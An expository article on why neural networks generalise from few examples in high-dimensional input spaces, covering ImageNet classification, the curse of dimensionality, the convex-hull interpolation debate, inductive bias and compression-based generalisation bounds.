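# How neural networks learn concepts from sparse data in high-dimensional spaces

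## What it means for a network to learn the concept "dog"

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters using examples, and the trained network then maps new inputs to answers. In image classification, the input is a photograph and the answer is a category, such as "dog" or "truck". These networks correctly classify most new photographs, even though the training examples are a tiny fraction of the photographs that could exist. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and physics have studied why this is possible.

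### The photograph as a point in input space

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the intensities of red, green and blue. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) cropped their photographs to 224 × 224 pixels before passing them to ResNet-50, a network with fifty layers of adjustable weights. Each cropped photograph therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector, which gives the coordinates of one point in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

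The input space has one dimension for each pixel value, so every possible picture of a given size is a point in it, including television static and pictures nobody will ever take.

A single coordinate gives very little information about whether a photograph shows a dog. If the numbers run row by row, coordinate 70,000 is the red intensity of the pixel in row 105, column 38, and hardly any value it takes is evidence for or against a dog. Distances in this space are not much more informative. Moving the camera slightly to the left changes nearly every coordinate, because each pixel now records a different bit of fur or grass. Two photographs of the same dog can therefore be further apart than a photograph of a brown dog and one of a brown cushion in the same light.

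### Layers, feature space and the readout

A network processes the vector in steps, its layers. In the simplest design, which Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, sets out, each unit of a layer takes the numbers $z$ from the layer before, multiplies them by its own weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \max(0, u).$$

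A unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.2 receives the inputs 2 and 0.7. The weighted sum plus the bias is 0.5, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 1.5, the sum falls to −0.3 and the unit outputs zero. The cut-off at zero matters because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

ResNet-50 uses convolutions, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position of the image. Its first layer turns the photograph into a 112 × 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position. These 802,816 numbers are more than five times as many as the network received, so the early layers do not simply compress the image. Later stages shrink the grid and increase the count at each position, ending with a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers per position. The network then averages over the 49 positions to produce one vector of 2,048 numbers.

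That vector is the network's representation of the photograph. It consists of the activations, or unit outputs, that the network computes for this input, and it is a point in a feature space. Every layer has its own feature space, but the term usually refers to that of the last layer before the answer. The dog photograph therefore corresponds to two points, one in a pixel space with 150,528 dimensions and one in a feature space with 2,048. The image format fixes the first point, but the second depends on the network's parameters and so moves during training.

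The final step is the readout, a single linear layer that turns the representation $h$ into one score per category:

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c.$$

With 1,000 categories this takes 1,000 × 2,048 weights and 1,000 biases, a little over two million parameters. The softmax formula, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The network's answer is the category with the highest probability.

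The border between two categories $a$ and $b$ lies where their scores are equal, so $(w_a - w_b) \cdot h + (b_a - b_b) = 0$. This border is flat in feature space but can be bent and folded in complicated ways in input space. The layers before the readout produce all of the bending, and a linear readout can succeed only if those layers map dog inputs to a region that a flat surface separates from other inputs.

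### The concept as a rule over inputs

In classification, a concept is a rule that determines whether each input belongs to a category. The concept "dog" is then a function $c(x)$ that equals 1 if the photograph $x$ shows a dog and 0 if it does not. This is much narrower than the everyday sense of "concept" because it leaves out barking, vets, and nearly everything else a person knows about dogs.

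Nobody has written this rule down in terms of pixel values, but people have applied it to particular photographs and recorded the labels. The best-known collection of these labels is ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's makers queried image search engines in several languages, then showed the candidate photographs to paid online workers along with a definition of the category. The workers voted on whether each photograph contained the thing defined, and a photograph entered the category only if a convincing majority said it did. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.

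In the commonly used version of ImageNet, 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds and none is "dog" itself, so the concept "dog" is the union of those 120 categories. A network trained on them in effect learns to classify a photograph as a dog if the highest-scoring category is any of the breeds. This learned rule classifies every possible input, including static. The network has learned the concept if its rule agrees with the intended one on the inputs that the definition of error specifies.

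### Training and the two errors

Training begins with random parameters. A loss function measures how bad the network's output is for one labelled example. For classification, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct category, $\ell = -\log p_y$. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 categories has a loss of about 6.9 on each photograph. The loss falls to about 0.1 when the network assigns the correct category a probability of 0.9.

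Gradient descent then changes all the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces the average loss most steeply:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \hat{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is the average loss over the examples and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For the readout the step has a simple form. Each category's weight vector changes by $-\eta (p_c - 1)h$ if $c$ is the correct category and by $-\eta p_c h$ if it is not. Suppose the photograph shows a beagle and the network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.001. The step adds 0.999 times $\eta h$ to the beagle weights and subtracts a small multiple of $h$ from every other category's. For the earlier layers, an application of the chain rule from calculus (backpropagation) yields the corresponding changes.

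In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and no step includes a description of a dog. Kaiming He and colleagues used 256 photographs per step for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the 1.28 million training photographs.

The average loss over the $P$ training examples is the training error. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. In Favero's notation,

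$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\nu=1}^{P} \ell\big(f(x_\nu;\theta), y_\nu\big), \qquad \mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell\big(f(x;\theta), y\big)\big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $y$ the label and $p$ the probability distribution from which the examples come. (Both errors can also count wrong answers in place of the loss, and published accuracies do this.) Training lowers the first quantity. The second is the one that anybody cares about. A table listing every training photograph with its label would have a training error of zero and no answer at all for a new dog.

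Researchers cannot compute the generalisation error exactly because $p$ is unknown, so they estimate it on a test set of photographs that were not used in training. For ResNet-50, He and colleagues report that the top category was wrong for 22.85% of 50,000 test photographs, and the statistical uncertainty for a sample of that size is only about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate is unbiased only if no decisions are based on the test set, and common practice is a little lax about this. For example, *Growing to See* (2026) fits seven readouts with different learning rates and reports whichever scores best on *ImageNet*'s 50,000 public test photographs, which are called validation images. Choosing the best of seven can only raise the reported score, though hardly by much.

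In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) merged 253 ImageNet categories into ten broad ones, including dog, cat, bird, monkey and truck. The dog group combined 116 categories, with 145,273 training photographs and 5,800 test photographs. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, labeled 97.74% of the test dogs as dogs, along with 3.75% of the cats and 2.29% of the fungi. Across the nine other groups, it mislabeled about 85 of 6,850 test photographs as dogs. When the same kind of network had to choose among all 253 narrow categories, it chose the right one for only 63.57% of the dogs. Telling dogs from other things was evidently much easier to learn than telling breeds apart.

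The 97.74% should be discounted somewhat because the network had only ten answers to choose from, none of them wolf or fox, and dogs made up 46% of the test photographs. The network also did not start from random parameters.

### Pretraining

Wen and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet. This first round of training, on a broad task and usually a large dataset, is called pretraining. Other researchers can reuse the resulting parameters, and hence the feature space, for a new task. They can continue adjusting all the parameters, as Wen and colleagues did, or freeze the network and fit only a new linear readout on its features.

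Pretraining does not need category labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter network on tasks constructed from images alone. They then froze the network and fitted a linear readout to ImageNet's labelled photographs. The readout's accuracy on the validation images was within a percentage point of that of the strongest networks trained on captioned images. However, the pretraining data included ImageNet photographs, so the network learned its features partly from the same source as the test images.

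Pretraining datasets have grown to billions of images. Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Xray-Visual Models*, used billions of images from Facebook and Instagram, with their captions and hashtags, and report 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet. "Few examples" can therefore mean few examples of any kind, or few labelled examples in addition to billions of others.

### The same source and a different one

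The generalisation error refers to one distribution $p$, and the standard assumption is that training and test examples are independent draws from it. ImageNet comes close to meeting this assumption. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers took the training photographs from the existing collection, gathered more by the same procedure, and divided the new ones at random into validation and test sets. A low test error is therefore evidence of how well a network classifies photographs that people put online and search engines return for the names of dogs, but not necessarily of how well it classifies dogs filmed by a night-vision camera.

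Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a network receives in use come from a different source than its training data. The pictures may change even if the definition of a dog does not. Siméoni and colleagues list results for ViT-22B, a very large network pretrained by other researchers on labelled images. With a readout fitted to ImageNet, its accuracy was 89.5% on the usual validation images, 83.2% on a second collection of photographs for the same categories, 74.3% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult pictures, and 94.3% on a set of artistic renditions. These sets differ in difficulty and in the categories they include, so the gaps do not measure shift alone, but they show that a score on one test set cannot be taken as the accuracy of the learned concept everywhere.

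### The same scheme for text

Language models follow the same scheme, but their input is text. "The dog buried its" is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the input space has one dimension for each token position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of twenty tokens. The layers turn the text into a representation, again a vector of activations, and a linear readout gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

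The label is whatever token actually came next, so ordinary text can serve as pretraining data without anyone labelling it. Early work on images imitated this idea by hiding or shuffling parts of a picture and training a network to restore them, as Siméoni and colleagues recount. Unlike the dog photograph, "The dog buried its" has several plausible answers, including "bone", "toy" and "nose". The best possible output therefore spreads probability over several tokens, and the loss cannot fall to zero even for a perfect model.

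### The puzzle

The experiment by Wen and colleagues used 145,273 dog photographs, fewer than the 150,528 dimensions of the space that contains them. Each pixel value has 256 levels, so the number of possible pictures of that size has more than 362,000 digits, and no collection of photographs could come close to filling the space. Favero notes that general theoretical arguments, which assume little about the task, imply that learning with so many dimensions should be practically impossible. Yet the network will most likely classify a new photograph of a dog correctly, even though the photograph will almost certainly match none of the training photographs pixel for pixel and may not even be close to one.

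## Why no dataset can fill a high-dimensional space

The number of training examples needed to cover an input space densely grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Richard Bellman encountered this problem in dynamic programming and named it the curse of dimensionality. The simplest explanation of the network's success would require such dense coverage, because it assumes that every new photograph has a close match among the training photographs, whose label the network can in effect copy.

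The severity of the curse of dimensionality depends on how coverage is defined. One can count the regions of the space that contain an example, measure the distance from a new input to its nearest example, or check whether the new input lies between examples. No realistic dataset covers a high-dimensional space by any of these measures, but the third has also led to a dispute about whether neural networks interpolate at all.

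### Cells in a grid

Dividing each axis into ten equal intervals gives a line ten cells, a square 100, and a space of $d$ dimensions $10^d$. Covering every cell of a ten-dimensional space with one example each takes ten billion examples. A fifty-dimensional space has $10^{50}$ cells, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs could occupy at most about one in $10^{44}$ of them.

A coarser grid hardly helps. With only two intervals per axis, a fifty-dimensional grid still has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, cells, and two inputs in the same cell can differ by almost half the range in every coordinate.

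Fifty dimensions is a small number compared with the photographs' 150,528 pixel values or the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's feature space. But natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so fifty dimensions is a fairer test of whether data alone could fill the space.

### Distance to the nearest example

Suppose $P$ examples lie scattered evenly at random in a cube with edges of length 1. A ball of radius $r$ around a new input has volume $c_d r^d$, where $c_d$ depends only on the dimension. Apart from edge effects, it contains $P c_d r^d$ examples on average. The nearest example is therefore at roughly the radius where this number reaches one:

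$$r \approx (P c_d)^{-1/d} \propto P^{-1/d}.$$

On a line, ten times the data brings the nearest example ten times closer. The exponent $1/d$ destroys this benefit as the dimension grows:

| Dimension | Cells at ten per axis | Reduction in distance from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 2 times |
| 2 | 100 | 68% | 4 times |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 21% | 1,024 times |
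| 50 | $10^{50}$ | 4.5% | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ times |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 2.3% | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ times |

In fifty dimensions, going from a million photographs to ten billion would bring the nearest one only 17% closer. Halving the distance, starting from ImageNet, would take about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ photographs, well over a hundred billion for every person alive. Dividing the distance by $e \approx 2.7$ instead of 2 would take $e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$ times as much data.

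The distances are also large to begin with. In fifty dimensions, a ball of radius 1.34 has a volume of only about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so a million such balls would fill less than half of the cube even if none of them overlapped. More than half of all possible inputs are therefore more than 1.34 away from all of a million examples, even though the cube's edges have length 1. Two random points are about 2.9 apart, so the nearest example is not dramatically nearer than any other.

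Real photographs are much more clustered in the cube than random noise. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, computed distances in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images of 3,072 pixel values each. Two training images were 4,838 units apart on average, and the closest pair only 701. Images made of independent random pixel values would nearly all lie about 5,770 apart, and even the closest pair among 50,000 of them would be more than 5,000 apart. The rule $P^{-1/d}$ still holds for photographs, but $d$ is the number of directions in which they really vary, which may be far below 3,072.

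### What an assumption of smoothness can achieve

A distant neighbour is only a problem if the learner has to rely on it. Consider a learner that assumes nothing about the task except that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The usual formal version is the Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply the target function $f$ (a score for "dog", for example) can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

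If the learner copies the output of the nearest example, at distance $r$, its error is at most $Lr$. Since $r$ shrinks as $P^{-1/d}$, so does this bound.

No method can beat this rate without stronger assumptions. Suppose an input $x$ is at distance $r$ from its nearest training example, and two functions are both zero at every training example. One rises with slope $L$ to a peak of $Lr$ at $x$, and the other falls to $-Lr$. Both satisfy the Lipschitz condition and fit the data perfectly, so the learner cannot tell from the data which is correct. Whatever it predicts at $x$, it is wrong by at least $Lr$ for one of the two. The same construction works in all the gaps between examples at once, with the sign chosen separately in each gap, which extends the argument from a single input to the average over inputs.

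Favero describes how the generalisation error falls with the amount of data $P$ as $\mathcal{E}(P) \sim P^{-\beta}$. For the Lipschitz learner, with the absolute difference as the loss, $\beta = 1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension. In fifty dimensions $\beta$ is 0.02, so cutting the error from 20% to 10% would take about $10^{15}$ times the data. Assuming a smoother function, with $s$ bounded derivatives, raises the exponent to $s/d$. This is still tiny unless $s$ grows with $d$, and it is hard to see why the concept "dog" should be that smooth in pixel space.

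The argument proves that a learner that succeeds in high dimensions with a realistic amount of data must use more than local smoothness. Favero similarly concludes that learnable data must have some underlying structure. The argument doesn't prove that a particular concept, such as "dog", is hard to learn, because it considers the worst case over all Lipschitz functions, most of which don't resemble anything people would want to learn.

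### Inside or outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of examples consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. For points on a line, it is the interval from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A common definition counts a prediction as interpolation if the new input lies inside the hull of the training examples and as extrapolation if it lies outside. (Many papers also use "interpolation" for a model that fits its training data with zero error, which is a different matter.)

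Many researchers assumed that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that networks hardly ever interpolate if interpolation means handling a new input that lies inside the convex hull of the training data. With realistic amounts of data and more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost surely lies outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and noted that data of high intrinsic dimension force a model to extrapolate, even if training and test examples come from the same source.

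Nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional body is close to its surface. The outer 5% of a disc's radius contains about 10% of its area, but the outer 5% of a 100-dimensional ball's radius contains 99.4% of its volume, because $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006. New points therefore almost always land in this outer layer, where few examples lie further out to enclose them.

For points spread evenly in a ball, Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold of $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, about $10^{13}$ at $d = 100$. Below it, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of the examples tends to zero as the dimension grows. They mistakenly state that above it the probability tends to one. The 1988 theorem they rely on concerns whether every one of the $N$ points lies outside the hull of the others. Somewhat above the threshold, at least one of the $N$ points probably falls inside the hull of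 the others, but this does not imply that a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of all $N$.

The correct requirement is much larger. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reviews how many random points it takes for their convex hull to fill most of a body's volume, so that a new random point probably falls inside the hull. The number is about $2.139^d$ for a solid cube and $d^{d/2}$ for a ball. The cube therefore needs about $3 \times 10^{16}$ points in 50 dimensions and $10^{33}$ in 100, while the ball needs about $3 \times 10^{42}$ and $10^{100}$. These formulas are limits for growing dimension, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful, but the error in the published theorem makes the case of Balestriero and colleagues look weaker than it is. Chakraborti and colleagues also prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions,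 the hull fills only a vanishing part of the volume unless the number of points grows exponentially with dimension.

### The hull in pixels and in features

Images are not random points in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues repeated the test on images from ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels). They reduced each image to between 1 and 147 numbers, either by keeping a patch from its centre or by blurring and shrinking the whole image. They counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell roughly exponentially as they kept more numbers, and it was negligible long before they reached the full image. For comparison, 147 numbers are about 0.1% of the numbers in an ImageNet photograph.

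Some months earlier, Yousefzadeh had tested complete images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull, meaning that a flat surface could separate it from all the training images. However, the test images were not extremely far from the hull. The furthest one in CIFAR-10 was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter and much closer than random points would have been.

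Even if a new photograph of a dog lies outside the hull of the training photographs in pixel space, it might lie between old dog photographs in feature space, the space of representations the network computes. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, which turns each photograph into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and checked whether test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs, using about a million ImageNet photographs for training and 100,000 for testing. For comparison, they used an untrained ResNet-18 and a random linear projection of the pixels.

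| Test photographs inside the hull (ImageNet) | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Untrained ResNet-18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping more of the 512 numbers can only lower these shares, because a point that is a weighted average of training points in all 512 coordinates is also one in any 30 of them. At most about 1% of the test photographs, and probably almost none, are therefore inside the hull in the complete feature space, so a million photographs don't fill this space any more than they fill the pixel space. Yousefzadeh found a similar result for CIFAR-10, where all test images were outside the hull in the 64-dimensional last layer of a trained residual network.

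### Does the hull measure the right thing?

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate, and that whether a model extrapolates does not indicate how well it generalises. Their evidence for the second conclusion is good. If practically every test image is outside the hull and the network classifies most of them correctly, hull membership cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The table offers further support that they do not stress. The pretrained and untrained networks have almost the same share of test photographs inside the hull. Yet a readout can recognise a thousand categories from the pretrained network's features, while the untrained network's features are far less useful.

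Moving test images into the hull even reduces accuracy. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point on the hull of the training images. A network's accuracy fell from more than 90% on the originals to 33% on the replacements. The network was now interpolating by the definition above, but the replacements are weighted averages of training photographs, and most look so vague that people would struggle to classify them too.

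The convex hull fails to account for the shape of the data. If 100 training points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their hull is a polygon with 100 corners, and every other point on the circle lies outside it. A new point on the circle therefore always counts as extrapolation, however many examples there are, even in two dimensions, where the curse of dimensionality doesn't apply. Yet along the circle the new point lies between two training points, never more than about 0.03 from the nearer one. With 1,000 examples, that distance would be at most about 0.003.

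Conversely, a point can be inside the convex hull of the training examples but far from all of them. In a fifty-dimensional cube with training examples only at the corners, the centre is more than 3.5 edge lengths from every example, so a learner that relies on nearby examples would have none to use there.

Balestriero and colleagues built a case of the first kind by sampling points from a curve that bends through many dimensions. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, because the position along it determines all the coordinates. Even so, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. They took this as a reply to people who hope that low-dimensional data make interpolation feasible, and the reply holds if interpolation means falling inside the hull. But learning on such a curve doesn't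 seem to require interpolation in that sense. The distance to the nearest example shrinks as $1/P$, however many dimensions the curve bends through, so a learner that copied the nearest example's output would improve quickly even though it would be extrapolating, in the hull sense, almost every time.

Their title is therefore formally correct but less alarming than it sounds. They seem to accept part of this, since they end by asking for geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that fit generalisation better.

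### Replies and later work

In a direct reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the facts about the hull but argues that a layer's activations lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, and that one should look for the hull in that surface's coordinates. To find such coordinates, he trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then fitted an autoencoder to the 128 activations of the last hidden layer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct it. He fed the reconstructed activations to the original readout. With a narrow layer of eight units, or in some cases only four, the classifier kept essentially its full accuracy, and almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images in those coordinates.

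The result is suggestive, but the method may partly explain it. With ten categories, a readout's answer depends only on the nine differences between scores, so it is not very surprising that eight or so coordinates are enough. A network with 1,000 categories could need many more. Balestriero and colleagues had also warned that reducing dimensions distorts the hull. They took the corners of high-dimensional cubes, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions using eight popular methods. All the plots lost this property and wrongly suggested interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his coordinates retain what the readout needs, but not that they preserve which points lie inside the hull of others.

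His other experiment is more useful because it compares the hull with distance to the nearest training image. With sixteen units in the narrow layer, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could test whether being inside made a correct classification more likely after accounting for distance. Distance was the main predictor. Test images close to a training image were more often classified correctly, whether or not they were inside the hull, and the effect of being inside was inconsistent across networks and datasets. For some measures of distance, the pattern failed in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were also poor classifiers. The link between distance and accuracy was stronger in the better networks. The networks were small and the image datasets easy, but the finding is consistent with the circle and cube examples, and closeness to the training data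 in the learned coordinates looks like a better notion of coverage than being inside the hull.

Distance from the hull may still matter even if membership does not. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite work on visual analogies in which networks' performance declined with distance from the hull. They propose the phrase "extrapolation within the scope of the training set", because X-rays are also outside the hull of CIFAR-10, yet nobody expects a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify them. A similar compromise has appeared in optimisation, where engineers use a fitted model only in a region in which they trust it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues in saying that the plain hull may be too conservative for this purpose, and discusses an enlarged hull with a margin around it.

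*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts both sides of the dispute. Most predictions extrapolate beyond the hull but come close to interpolating along the surface on which the data lie, and networks are probably poor at going beyond that surface. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) provides some evidence for this limitation. It describes each input by how the network's output would respond to a small change in each parameter. Training on the digits 0 to 4 separated those digits into distinct groups in this space, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed up. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the training and test data were more similar in this space. This correlation is probably stronger evidence than the groups, which appear in a low-dimensional plot that may misrepresent the geometry.

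All these measures of closeness depend on a trained network. In pixel space, the training photo nearest to a new photo of a dog may well show a brown cushion, and even ten billion training photos would do little to change that. If the new photo ends up near photos of other dogs in feature space, that is because training arranged the space that way, from examples that cover almost none of it.

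## Why examples alone never settle a concept

Training examples determine a rule's answers only on the inputs they contain. If a network also answers correctly on other inputs, something besides the examples, called its inductive bias, must have favoured the right rule over wrong ones that fit the examples equally well. Every learner needs an inductive bias to generalise, even when the input space is small enough to list in full.

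### A concept with ten features

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each animal, such as whether it has fur and whether it barks. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. A rule labels each input "dog" or "not dog", so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. Suppose a learner receives correct labels for 500 different inputs, nearly half of them all. Each label halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves $2^{524}$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{157}$.

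For any of the 524 unseen inputs, the remaining rules form pairs whose two members differ only on that input, which one classifies as "dog" and the other as "not dog". Exactly half of the remaining rules therefore classify it as a dog, even if every labelled animal that barks is a dog and none of the others are. More examples don't help either. After 1,023 labels, only two rules are left, and they classify the last input differently.

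Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that generalizing from examples requires bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite the report in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* and apply the same requirement to neural networks, which can represent nearly any rule. They point out that $C$ categories and $T$ test inputs allow $C^T$ labellings of the test set, all compatible with a perfect score on the training set. ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 50,000 test photographs allow $10^{150{,}000}$ labellings, almost all of them very inaccurate.

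### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that, averaged over all possible rules, every learner has the same expected error on unseen inputs. Suppose that all $2^{1024}$ rules are equally likely to be the true one. After 500 labels, the remaining $2^{524}$ are still equally likely, so an unseen input is as likely to have one label as the other. Any learner's expected error on unseen inputs is therefore exactly 50%, whether it is a neural network or a procedure that always predicts the opposite of what the examples suggest.

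Assuming that all rules are equally likely practically rules out patterns, even though it sounds neutral. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most about one rule in 17 million has a description that short. Every other rule takes at least 1,000 bits to describe, which is hardly shorter than listing its 1,024 labels. "It barks" is a very unusual rule by this standard, and so are most rules anyone would want to learn.

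The theorem therefore implies that a learner can beat chance only if its preferences match the tasks it meets, not that all learners are equally good in practice. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that many people took the theorem as a reason to build a specialised learner for each problem. The field has instead moved towards a single design, the transformer, for images, text and much else. Wilson attributes its success to the fact that neural networks favour rules with short descriptions and natural data tends to follow such rules.

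### Excluding rules and disfavouring them

A hard bias, or restriction bias in Wilson's terms, excludes some rules. A learner in the ten-feature example might allow only rules that depend on at most one feature. There are 22 of these: each feature, the opposite of each feature, "always dog" and "never dog". If the true rule is "it barks", a random example eliminates about half of the wrong rules. After ten examples, an average of only about 0.02 wrong rules remain, so the labels of the other 1,014 inputs are usually settled. But if the true rule is "it barks and has fur", this learner will never find it, however much data it gets. Convolution, which restricts a layer's units to small patches of the image, is a hard bias towards locality.

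A soft bias keeps all the rules and prefers some of them. Wilson's running example is a polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ of high order, which he fits by minimising

$$-\log p(y \mid f(x)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data, and the second penalises the coefficients, more heavily for higher powers. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient on $x^{15}$ is penalised 16,384 times as heavily as an equal one on $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, the best curve is a straight line. If they don't, the best curve uses higher powers only as much as it needs to fit the data. Wilson fitted a second-order polynomial, an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial and a penalised fifteenth-order polynomial to each of three functions of different complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others on every function and at every training-set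 size.

We can describe both kinds of bias by giving each rule $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, its weight before any data arrive. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes all rules have the same weight. A hard bias sets some weights to zero, and a soft bias makes them unequal. Suppose a rule whose description takes $K$ bits has weight $2^{-K}$. "It barks, except for input 731" needs about ten more bits than "it barks", because it has to specify one of 1,024 inputs. The two rules were tied when all weights were equal, but now the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "it barks".

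### A guarantee for compressible rules

Such a preference comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be the training error of rule $h$ on $n$ examples and $R(h)$ its generalisation error, both counted as shares of wrong answers. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every rule satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Wilson reproduces the short proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a rule fixed in advance exceeds its training error by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Each rule gets its own margin $t$, just large enough for this probability to equal $\delta P(h)$, where the weight $P(h)$ must not depend on the data. Since the weights add up to at most one, the probability that at least one rule exceeds its margin is at most $\delta$. The guarantee therefore also covers whichever rule training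 picks after seeing the data.

For the weights, Wilson uses $2^{-K(h)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. Nobody can calculate $K$ in general, but any compressed file of $C$ bits that reproduces the rule gives an upper limit:

$$\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} \le C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C.$$

For a rule that compresses to 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), with ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the two logarithmic terms add only 26 to the 69,315 from $C \ln 2$. The gap is at most $\sqrt{69{,}341 / 2{,}560{,}000} \approx 0.165$, so the error on new photographs is at most 16.5 percentage points above the training error.

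The number of input dimensions does not appear in this formula. Halving the gap takes four times as much data, compared with about $10^{15}$ times as much for the nearest-example learner in fifty dimensions. The number of examples needed for a given gap grows only in proportion to the length of the rule.

Ordinary networks are too large, uncompressed, for this formula to guarantee anything. ResNet-50's readout alone has about two million parameters, or 66 million bits at 32 bits each, and for that length the formula allows a gap of 421 percentage points. A useful bound requires compressing the trained network to a tiny fraction of its nominal size while keeping its accuracy, which is possible for some networks. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence. To get that bound from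 the formula above, the network would have to compress to about 4,000 bits even with no training error, although refined versions of the bound allow somewhat more.

### Random labels and double descent

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones and found that convolutional networks could still fit them perfectly. The same kind of network generalised well when trained on the true labels. For several years, these two observations seemed to many researchers to contradict the theory of generalisation.

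The standard theories of the time judged a learner by all the rules it could represent. One measure of this, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the learner could label in every possible way. A network that can fit random labels scores very poorly on this measure. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple."

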